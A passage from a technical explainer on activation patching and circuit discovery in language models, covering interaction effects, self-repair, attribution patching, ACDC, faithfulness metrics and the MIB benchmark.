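where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. When denoising, the patching effect is the divergence of the corrupted run minus that of the patched run. This metric penalises overshooting as well as falling short, so a circuit that leaves out the harmful heads and beats the full model doesn't get a perfect score.

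But KL divergence also counts changes unrelated to the task. Suppose the clean run gives "Mary" 50%, "John" 2%, "the" 40% and "a" 8%, and a patched run swaps the probabilities of "the" and "a". The divergence is about 0.51, although the probabilities of both names, and therefore their logit difference, are unchanged. KL divergence can also miss harmful components. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the first two names, it detected the three name movers but neither negative name mover.

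### Recommendations

Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement because the model can process the resulting prompt normally. They would use noise only if no similar replacement of the same length exists. They also suggest corrupting different tokens in turn, since one choice can miss components that another finds. They recommend patching single layers before groups of layers, so that a joint effect isn't mistaken for a local one.

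Heimersheim and Nanda advise exploring an unfamiliar behaviour with prompts that differ in one narrow respect, which helps identify what each component tracks. Testing a finished circuit by noising all the components outside it requires prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles.

Both papers prefer the logit difference. It is unaffected by components that raise the scores of all names equally, and it roughly matches how a transformer works, since each component adds its output to the residual stream. (Nanda co-wrote both papers, so their agreement isn't independent.) Heimersheim and Nanda still advise computing several metrics, which takes little extra computation once the model has run. Accuracy is useful for confirming a circuit but misleading when searching for one, because it can attribute the whole effect to whichever component happens to change the model's answer to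 the right one.

### Patching from an unrelated source

When a clean activation restores the right answer, a source control tests whether it did so by carrying the information the model needed. The control patches the same place with an activation that lacks that information. *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (Tai, 2026) ran such controls on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B as they solved maths problems step by step. Neither model was specifically trained for reasoning.

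Tai added misleading text to school maths problems, either a riddle or worked examples with wrong answers. He kept only the problems that a model solved without this text and got wrong with it. He then replaced the output of one layer as the model generated the first token of its answer. He chose the layer on one set of problems and ran the controls on 100 others. The percentages show how often the final answer became correct:

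| Model and misleading text | Same problem, clean run | Random numbers | Zeros | Clean run, another layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, riddle | 45% | 42% | 31% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, riddle | 40% | 42% | 20% | 25% |
| Llama3-8B, wrong examples | 70% | 52% | 52% | 12% |

With the riddles, random numbers of a similar size worked about as well as the clean activation. The models could already solve these problems, so anything that stopped them from following the riddle might have brought back the right answer. The samples are too small to show that the two are equivalent. For Llama3-8B, the 95% interval for the advantage of the clean activation runs from −6.7 to 12.0 points. With the wrong examples, the clean activation did 18 points better (8 to 28), but that result comes from a single set of random numbers. The random numbers still corrected about half of the answers.

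In a smaller test on 31 riddle problems, Tai used the same replacement activation for every problem. Qwen2.5-7B then answered 55% correctly, compared with 61% when each problem received its own clean activation. Most of the recovery in this test therefore didn't depend on information about the particular problem, which patching with clean activations alone could not have shown.

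## Why a component's effect depends on the rest of the network

In the earlier invented example, denoising a component restored 75% of the behaviour, but noising it removed only 12.5%, because its effect depended on the state of the rest of the network. Vaidvanathan and colleagues worked out what controls this gap and measured it in GPT-2 small and several other models.

### Four outputs and three effects

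Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt, and M(a) the activation that component M has on the clean prompt. Y is the output, here the logit difference. Two ordinary runs and two patched runs give four values:

| Output | Prompt | Activation of M | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | clean | clean | 3 |
| Y(a′) | corrupted | corrupted | −1 |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | corrupted | clean (denoising) | 2 |
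| Y(a, M(a′)) | clean | corrupted (noising) | 2.5 |

The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the gain from denoising, and the natural indirect effect (NIE) is the loss from noising. The interaction effect (INT) combines all four outputs:

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) = 2 − (−1) = 3

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) = 3 − 2.5 = 0.5

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′) = 3 − 2 − 2.5 − 1 = −2.5

If we add PIE and INT, the terms Y(a′, M(a)) and Y(a′) cancel, which leaves Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)). So NIE = PIE + INT for any network. The component matters less when the rest of the network is clean if INT is negative, and more if INT is positive.

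The effect of everything other than M, called the pure direct effect, is Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) = 3.5. The total difference between the clean and corrupted runs is 3 + 3.5 − 2.5 = 4. The −2.5 comes from M and the rest of the network together, so we have to decide how to assign it before we can divide the total between them.

For the pure AND and OR mechanisms, let Y be 1 if the behaviour is present and 0 if it is absent. Under AND, only Y(a) is 1, so INT is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. Under OR, only Y(a′) is 0, so INT is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

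The names of these effects vary between papers, so it is safer to check the formulas. Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for the effect called the PIE here. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who used that name for the effect that noising measures. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls that effect the indirect effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, call it the total effect, because they treat the component's activation, rather than the prompt, as the cause.

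### Where the interaction comes from

Information can bypass any component in a transformer. An attention head, for example, adds its output to the residual stream, but the stream and the other heads in the same layer also carry information past it. A patch replaces the head's output and leaves this other information unchanged. Later layers then process the sum of the two. Because those layers contain nonlinear steps, such as the softmax that sets attention weights, the patch's effect can depend on the information that bypassed the head. If the layers only multiplied by constants and added, the effect would be the same whatever that information was.

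Suppose a network's residual stream holds a single number, the sum of the component and its bypass. The corrupted prompt sets both to 0, and the clean prompt sets the component to 1 and the bypass to 2. If the later layers multiply the sum by 3, the PIE and the NIE are both 3 and INT is 0. If they square the sum, the PIE is 1² − 0² = 1, the NIE is 3² − 2² = 5, and INT is 4.

That 4 is the change in the component (1) times the change in the bypass (2) times the second derivative of the square (2). Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the general version for vectors, in which δ_M is the change in the component's output and δ_B the change in the bypass:

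INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × max ‖H‖

H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the residual stream, whereas influence functions use the Hessian of the training loss. H̄ is the average of H over the parallelogram whose corners are the residual streams of the four runs, and max ‖H‖ is the strongest curvature in any direction within that parallelogram. INT is positive when the curve steepens and negative when it flattens out, as in the OR mechanism, where a second clean component adds nothing.

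INT is zero if either the component or the bypass has the same activation on both prompts, or if the later layers add their separate effects. The last condition often holds in transformers made with Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into network parameters. Researchers test circuit-finding methods on these networks because they know the correct circuit in advance. In 99 of the 129 compiled programs that Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked, INT was essentially zero for every component and prompt pair. Success on these networks is therefore weak evidence that a method works on a real language model.

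### How far the two rankings disagree

The bound suggests that noising and denoising should agree when the two prompts are similar. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in a model by NIE and again by PIE, and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt only switches one word between singular and plural. For indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when they swapped the names and 0.509 when they used unrelated names. It fell to 0.15 with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium.

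Many heads do almost nothing on a given task, and their order may be close to arbitrary, which could account for part of the low correlations. But the disagreement also affects some of the most important heads. These are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs with unrelated names in GPT-2 small:

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | PIE rank | NIE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
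| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

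Head 9.9 is a name mover that copies "Mary" to the output. Restoring its clean activation in a corrupted run about Alice, Bob and Carol raises the logit difference by 2.575. Corrupting the head in the clean run, which is called noising, lowers it by only 0.294, about a ninth as much. Head 9.6 is also a name mover, but noising it raises the logit difference, so an experimenter who used only noising would conclude that this head harms the model's performance.

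The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Restoring one of them in the corrupted run has almost no effect, because that run contains no "Mary" for the name movers to copy. In the clean run, the name movers depend on the signal from these heads, and corrupting head 5.5 lowers the metric by 1.082.

The two rankings therefore miss different parts of the circuit. The 26 heads with the highest PIE include only 14 of the 26 circuit heads, and only one of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads (head 5.5). The 26 with the highest NIE include 19 circuit heads, among them all nine of these, but not name mover 9.6, backup head 9.0 and five others. Ranking by absolute NIE would add four of the missing seven. The PIE also varies widely across prompt pairs, with a standard deviation larger than its mean for 22 of the 26 circuit heads.

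### Backup heads and self-repair

Researchers had seen signs of this problem before anyone measured INT in language models. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only because they ablated all three name movers together and looked at what the remaining heads did.

McGrath and colleagues found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts and compared two measures for each layer. The first was the layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer if all other layers keep their outputs. The second was the fall in that logit when they ablated the layer and let later layers recompute. In most cases the fall was smaller than the direct effect, although it would be expected to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt the layers that follow.

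Two changes in later layers explained this. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70% of the loss. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads might come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so that can't be the general explanation.

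*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) looked for the same effect in single heads and on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. In some cases it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

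LayerNorm causes part of the repair, without any response from other heads or MLP layers. Before computing the logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Suppose the stream is the pair (4, 3), whose size is 5, and the logit is the first number after division, 4/5 = 0.8. A head that supplied 1 of the 4 has a direct effect of 1/5 = 0.2. Without the head, the stream is (3, 3), whose size is about 4.24, and the logit is about 0.71. The logit falls by only 0.09, rather than 0.2, because the remaining values are divided by a smaller number. As a rough indication, Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

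They traced another part to individual neurons that partly cancel a head's output. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The word "repair" is therefore a little misleading, because both mechanisms could exist for reasons other than fixing damage. The backup heads probably aren't just spares either, since Rushing and Nanda also saw them copying names on general text.

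Cancellation also seems to be common in runs without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of neighbouring layers and found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one wrote in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. Removing the output often made the next layer's output point in the same direction as the missing one, though they caution that such a large change puts the model in a state it never normally enters. GPT-2, the source of most of the evidence on interactions, was one of the two families without this pattern, so it may not be typical of newer models.

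### Interactions within a group

Researchers usually score components one at a time and then use the scores to choose a group. But the effect of patching a group also depends on how its members affect one another. For two components A and B, Vaidvanathan and colleagues write the joint effect of noising as

joint effect = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

where xINT is the cross-interaction. For example, they tested GPT-2 small on the task of completing the year in which a war ended. Ablating one early MLP layer lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating another lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The cross-interaction is 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = 0.216, which suggests that each layer partly covers for the other.

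The signs of xINT are the reverse of those for INT. Under OR, noising either component alone leaves the output unchanged and noising both lowers it by 1, so xINT is +1. Under AND, noising either component alone lowers the output by 1 and noising both still lowers it by only 1, so xINT is −1.

Larger groups also have interactions among three or more components. Their theorem shows that the joint effect is the sum of the individual NIEs and the cross-interactions of every subset with at least two members. A group of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets.

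The indirect object circuit shows how much these terms can matter. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of its 26 heads with those from a prompt with unrelated names, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they did this to all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. In 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, replacing the outputs of all the heads lowered the logit difference less than replacing those of the circuit's 26.

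Replacing only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so these heads help when the circuit is intact. When the circuit had already been replaced, replacing them as well raised the logit difference by 1.08, so they had been pushing the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52. Faithfulness tests only the first situation, in which the circuit is clean and everything else is ablated, so a good score does not show what the other heads do when the circuit fails.

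Testing groups also shows that not all backup heads matter more once the name movers are ablated. Four of the eight behave much like name movers and have a negative INT, and for three of these four the NIE hardly changed. Wang and colleagues had selected heads whose effect was large enough after the ablation, so a head could qualify without having changed. Among the heads that did change, the NIE of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24), although its INT was almost zero.

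### Missed causes

Mueller connects these findings to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither rock seems to be a cause when we consider them one at a time. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have hit the bottle a moment later, they call it preemption. Backup heads are an example of preemption. They usually compensate only partially for an ablated head, so ablation can still identify that head as a cause. To find the backup heads, we have to ablate the first head and test again.

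Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model. When several components support the same answer, each normally adds something we can measure.

Mueller points out that A can cause B, and B can cause C, without A causing C. A boulder rolling towards a hiker makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive. In the same way, a component can strongly affect a second component that affects the output, yet have no effect on the output itself. If we only keep components that change the output, we may never learn how the model computes an important intermediate step. Mueller found such a case in Pythia-70M, a small model. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature that promotes the next item, but none of the components that influence that feature. When he measured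 effects on that feature instead of on the output, he found earlier features that detect numbers, followed by features that detect increasing sequences of numbers.

### What researchers can do about it

One option is to accept the error. Rushing and Nanda argue that circuit analysis only needs to separate important components from unimportant ones, and that the important ones usually stand out even after partial repair. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if a backup replaces 70% of an effect, the remaining 30% is usually still visible. Accepting the error is reasonable for many components, but it fails for name movers 9.9 and 9.6, the two heads with the largest PIE in their circuit.

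Another approach is to remove INT from the measurement. Ranking by PIE does this, but it misses nearly all the heads that detect the repeated name. Choosing more similar prompts also makes INT small, but it can hide the same heads. When the names are swapped, all four induction heads fall outside the top 26 by NIE, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the names are unrelated.

Testing every combination of components would find every relevant component, but for 144 heads it would take about 2 × 10⁴³ patched runs per prompt pair. Wang and colleagues could search some of the combinations because they already had an idea of which heads did the same job. Mueller suggests either a greedy search, which adds one component at a time, or patching in both directions and keeping any component that shows an effect in either. Patching in both directions takes two runs per component instead of one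 and finds both parts of an AND or an OR mechanism.

Noising and denoising can both miss components that matter. Suppose a behaviour appears whenever at least two of three components are clean. If all three start clean, noising one leaves two clean and the behaviour persists. If all three start corrupted, denoising one isn't enough to restore it. The PIE, the NIE and INT are therefore zero for every component, which leaves a greedy search no basis for choosing which one to pick first.

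Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend reporting INT as a diagnostic, which takes no extra work for anyone who already patches in both directions. A large INT is a clear sign that a component's score depends on the prompts and on the state of other components, but it doesn't show which other components are involved, or how. For example, the induction heads and the negative name movers all have a positive INT, but the induction heads support the S-inhibition heads, while the negative name movers do more harm when the S-inhibition heads are working. Vaidvanathan and colleagues could interpret the values in GPT-2 small because earlier work had established what most of the heads do. In a less familiar model, a large INT is better treated as a reason to test that component together with others than as evidence of its role.

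## Fast approximations and automated circuit search

Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for each component, which is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. But Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B. Measuring average effects would require patching all of them again for each additional pair of prompts.

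### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects at once with a gradient. Let m(a) be the logit difference as a function of one component's activation a, with the prompt and the parameters fixed. If the activation changes by a small amount δ, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

m(a + δ) ≈ m(a) + δ · ∇m(a)

where ∇m(a) is the gradient with respect to the activation, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In noising, the activation starts at its clean value and moves to its corrupted one, so

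estimated change = (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∇m(a_clean)

For example, if the clean activation is (2, 1), the corrupted one is (0, 1.5) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.4), the estimate is −2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −1.2. The estimate for denoising reverses the difference and uses the gradient from the corrupted run.

Attribution patching takes two forward passes to collect the activations and one backward pass to compute the gradient for every activation. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Patching each of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL at each of 100 positions would take 120,000 forward passes, or 30,000 times as many. Nanda admits that this comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch positions separately only for the heads that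 matter.

The approximation treats the rest of the network as linear, so it works best for small changes. Nanda found that it worked decently for the outputs of single heads and badly for whole residual streams. He recommends using it to find candidates, which exact patching can then confirm. In this use, underrating a component is worse than overrating one, because exact patching will correct an overrated score, but nobody will check a component that was underrated.

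### Saturation and cancellation

Suppose the logit difference is 3 × min(x, 1), where x is a component's activation, equal to 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising x lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero. Attribution patching therefore estimates the change as (0 − 2) × 0 = 0 and misses the component's effect.

Attention weights behave similarly. When a head gives nearly all its attention to one position, a small change in its query barely affects the weights, but the corrupted query might send the attention elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues found many important queries and keys that attribution patching had ranked far too low. Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly with the corrupted query or key and uses the gradient only for what comes after. The same approach in the example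 computes the fall in min(x, 1) from 1 to 0 exactly, then multiplies this change by the remaining slope of 3 to get the correct answer of −3. The correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

AtP* also deals with effects that cancel. Suppose a component in the first of three layers adds 2 to the logit difference directly and subtracts 1.8 through layer 2, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimate is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, blocking layer 2 gives 2 and blocking layer 3 gives 0.02. AtP* adds the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one, which gives 1.01. This is much too high, but large enough for someone to check the component.

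Kramár and colleagues compared these estimates with exact patching in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested how well the estimates ranked the components, not how accurately they measured the size of each effect. Attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any alternative they tried, such as patching random groups, and AtP* missed fewer of these components. It did only somewhat worse on two unrelated texts, where the replacement changes far more than one fact. With many prompt pairs, the layer-by-layer correction helps less, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't on another.

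The AtP* paper also suggests a check for components that the method may still have missed. Patching random subsets of the unconfirmed components gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the size of any single component's effect. The check assumes that effects roughly add up within a subset.

### Scoring connections

Circuits consist of connections as well as components, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections, or edges, in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input:

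edge score = (u_corrupted − u_clean) · ∇L(input of v)

Here u is the sender's output, v is the receiver and L is a loss, such as the negative logit difference. EAP scores all edges with the same three passes, but saturation can again cause it to miss an important one.

Hanna and colleagues therefore combined EAP with integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which input words matter. Their method, EAP-IG, mixes the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each mixture and averages the gradients. With five steps, the mixtures are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean. If x in the example rises evenly with the clean share, it takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 3 at the first two values and 0 at the other three, so it averages 1.2 and the estimated change is −2 × 1.2 = −2.4. More steps would bring the estimate closer to the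 true change of −3.

Unlike plain EAP, EAP-IG can also use KL divergence from the clean run as its loss. Plain EAP takes its gradient only at the clean run, where the divergence is at its minimum, so the gradient is zero for every edge.

On each of six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores correlated with exact patching scores at above 0.8, and more strongly than EAP scores did. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all edges was further from the exact ranking than EAP's was. Its ranking was closer only among roughly the top 50 edges. One likely reason for the errors is that mixing the prompts changes the whole network at once, while an exact patch changes one edge.

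The circuits built from these scores also varied in faithfulness. For subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges, partly because they missed the essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which EAP-IG found. But on indirect object identification, scored by logit difference, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 80%.

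### Pruning one edge at a time

An earlier method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), searches for a circuit by removing edges and running the model each time. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this procedure:

1. Choose clean and corrupted prompts and a threshold τ. Store the corrupted activations and start with every edge in the circuit.
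2. Begin at the output and take one of the edges that lead into it. Give that edge its corrupted activation.
3. Measure how much this raises the KL divergence between the full model and the remaining circuit. If the rise is below τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Test the other edges into the same component, then move back through the network and repeat until no edges are left to test.

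With τ = 0.01, for example, ACDC removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence from 0.100 to 0.104, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.130. Removed edges stay corrupted during later tests, so ACDC can find part of an OR mechanism that noising single components would miss. It removes the half it tests first and keeps the other, so the alternative can't be seen in the final circuit. Conmy and colleagues found that the order in which ACDC tested edges changed the result on one of their tasks.

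For the task of completing the year in which a war ended, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier manual work had found. This was an important early success, but ACDC has to run the model for every edge, and its results depended heavily on the metric and the corrupted prompts. On two small networks compiled with Tracr, it recovered the known circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from corrupted prompts instead.

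### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers judge a circuit by three main criteria. The first is faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that survives when they ablate everything outside the circuit. A common formula is

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(model) − m(empty)]

where m is the logit difference and the empty circuit has every component ablated. If the full model scores 3, the empty circuit −1 and the circuit 2.6, faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 90%. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the model's without subtracting a baseline, which would give 87% here. The whole model is perfectly faithful to itself, so the criterion is informative only for circuits that leave a lot out. Even then, omissions can offset each other, and the score doesn't test whether anyone has understood what the remaining components do.

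A complete circuit contains everything that takes part in the behaviour, including backup heads and components that push towards the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues tested completeness by ablating the same heads in the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. A circuit with the three name movers but no backups could be faithful, but ablating the name movers would damage it more than it would damage the full model. The test covers only the combinations of heads that someone tries. Hanna and colleagues point out that it takes a lot of computation and that nobody knows which combinations are sensible to try.

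A minimal circuit has no unnecessary components. Minimality conflicts with completeness if researchers test components one at a time, because a backup head looks unnecessary until the head it backs up is removed. A minimal circuit also may not be unique. In an OR mechanism, where either of two parts is enough to produce the behaviour, two circuits that each contain a different part can be equally small and equally faithful.

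### How the ablation changes the score

Faithfulness also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices, including whether to ablate components or edges, what to replace the activations with, and whether to treat token positions separately. The paper compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same choices.

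They then retested the indirect object circuit. Its score of 87% had come from mean-ablating heads separately at each position. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores. With position-specific edges, which best match Wang and colleagues' claims about the circuit, the median was well above 100%. Replacing the means with activations from other prompts lowered the scores, as did ablating every position, and some combinations gave scores below 0%.

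A circuit's score also depends on whether we average the logit differences before dividing the circuit's by the model's, or divide for each prompt and then average the percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%, while averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which produced the lower score for their circuit. The percentages for individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands. Percentages can become this large when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, so the outliers may reveal little about the circuit, but the wide spread among ordinary prompts is harder to dismiss.

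Miller and colleagues also explained why ACDC had failed on a Tracr network that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of the network's edges supplies only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing that edge's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, but setting it to zero destroys the information. The reference circuit used to judge ACDC included the edge because its creators had assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the reference circuit and the search, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuit perfectly on both Tracr networks. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking positions counts as part of the task.

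### Different samples, different circuits

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how much a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it. They made 100 new datasets by sampling prompts from the original with replacement, and searched for a circuit using each. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges with 60 in common have an index of 60 / 140, or 0.43.

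Small changes in the data or the settings produced very different circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The approximations caused only part of this variation, since exact patching scores for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small also varied widely from prompt to prompt.

That variation may reflect real differences in how much an edge matters from prompt to prompt, and adding prompts makes the edge's average more certain. But when researchers use a cut-off to select edges, a small change in an average can change the circuit. With a cut-off of 0.010, an edge that averages 0.011 in one sample and 0.009 in the next is included the first time and excluded the second. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how stable the circuit is.

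More stable circuits aren't always more faithful. A method that always returned the same circuit, whatever the task, would have perfect overlap across samples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares EAP-IG with CEAP, which also adds up gradients between the corrupted and clean prompts. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and usually more, but they weren't consistently more faithful.

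### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Early studies mostly judged automated methods by how well they recovered circuits people had found by hand. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the methods on faithfulness, using fixed prompts, fixed replacements and a hidden test set. Its tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

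The benchmark tests each method's circuits at several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness across the range of sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best. If faithfulness were 1.2 at every size, the CPR would be 1.2 and the CMD 0.2. A circuit can get a high CPR by leaving out components that hurt performance, so the CMD is the better measure for explaining what the model does.

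In the original comparison, EAP-IG had the best average on both measures. Exact edge patching was the best method on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small but did badly in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also scores each edge separately, and because edges interact, these scores may not predict the effect of ablating hundreds of edges together.

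Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report later entries from three teams. One entry, the hybrid ensemble, averages the scores of EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges to remove. Another, sign filtering, resamples the data, discards edges whose scores switch between positive and negative, and then chooses the best combination of those that remain. These are some of the CMD scores:

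| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG, mixed inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| EAP-IG, mixed activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | not run |
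| Sign filtering | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

No method was best in every setting. The hybrid ensemble had the highest or joint highest CPR in all three settings where it was tested, but its team didn't test it on the two larger models. Sign filtering had a higher CPR than EAP-IG with mixed inputs in seven of nine settings. Its CMD was lower in three settings, equal in three and higher in three, including a clear failure on multiple choice in Llama-3.1.

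For a new model or task, EAP-IG with mixed inputs is still the safest first choice, since it has results in every setting and no failure of that size. The ensemble is worth its extra compute on a small model. With either method, resampling the prompts shows which edges are stable, and measuring the circuit's faithfulness still requires exact ablation of everything outside it.

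## What a successful patch does and does not show

An exact patch measures the effect of one replacement, but researchers usually want to draw a broader conclusion from it. Suppose that a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and that giving one component its activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" changes the answer to "Paris". A common line of reasoning then has five steps:

1. Patching this component changes the model's answer.
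2. So the component carries information about the landmark.
3. So it represents a particular variable, such as the landmark's city.
4. So the model normally uses the component to supply this variable.
5. So this is the place to edit if we want the model to give a different city.

Step 1 is a measurement. Step 2 follows if the patch did more than disrupt the corrupted run, and Tai's source controls were designed to test whether it did. Disruption is less of a worry here than with two names, because disruption alone is unlikely to produce "Paris" out of all the world's cities. Steps 3 to 5 need evidence that the patch alone can't provide.

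### From information to a named variable

The component might hold the Eiffel Tower's city, its country, its name or all three, and patching one pair of prompts doesn't show which. To test whether it represents a particular variable, we have to specify what that variable does. Causal abstraction does this with a simple causal model of the task, called the high-level model. Researchers match the model's variables to parts of the network and compare the two. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses a high-level model with two steps for indirect object identification. The model determines whether the subject's name comes first or second in the opening clause, then outputs the name in the other position.

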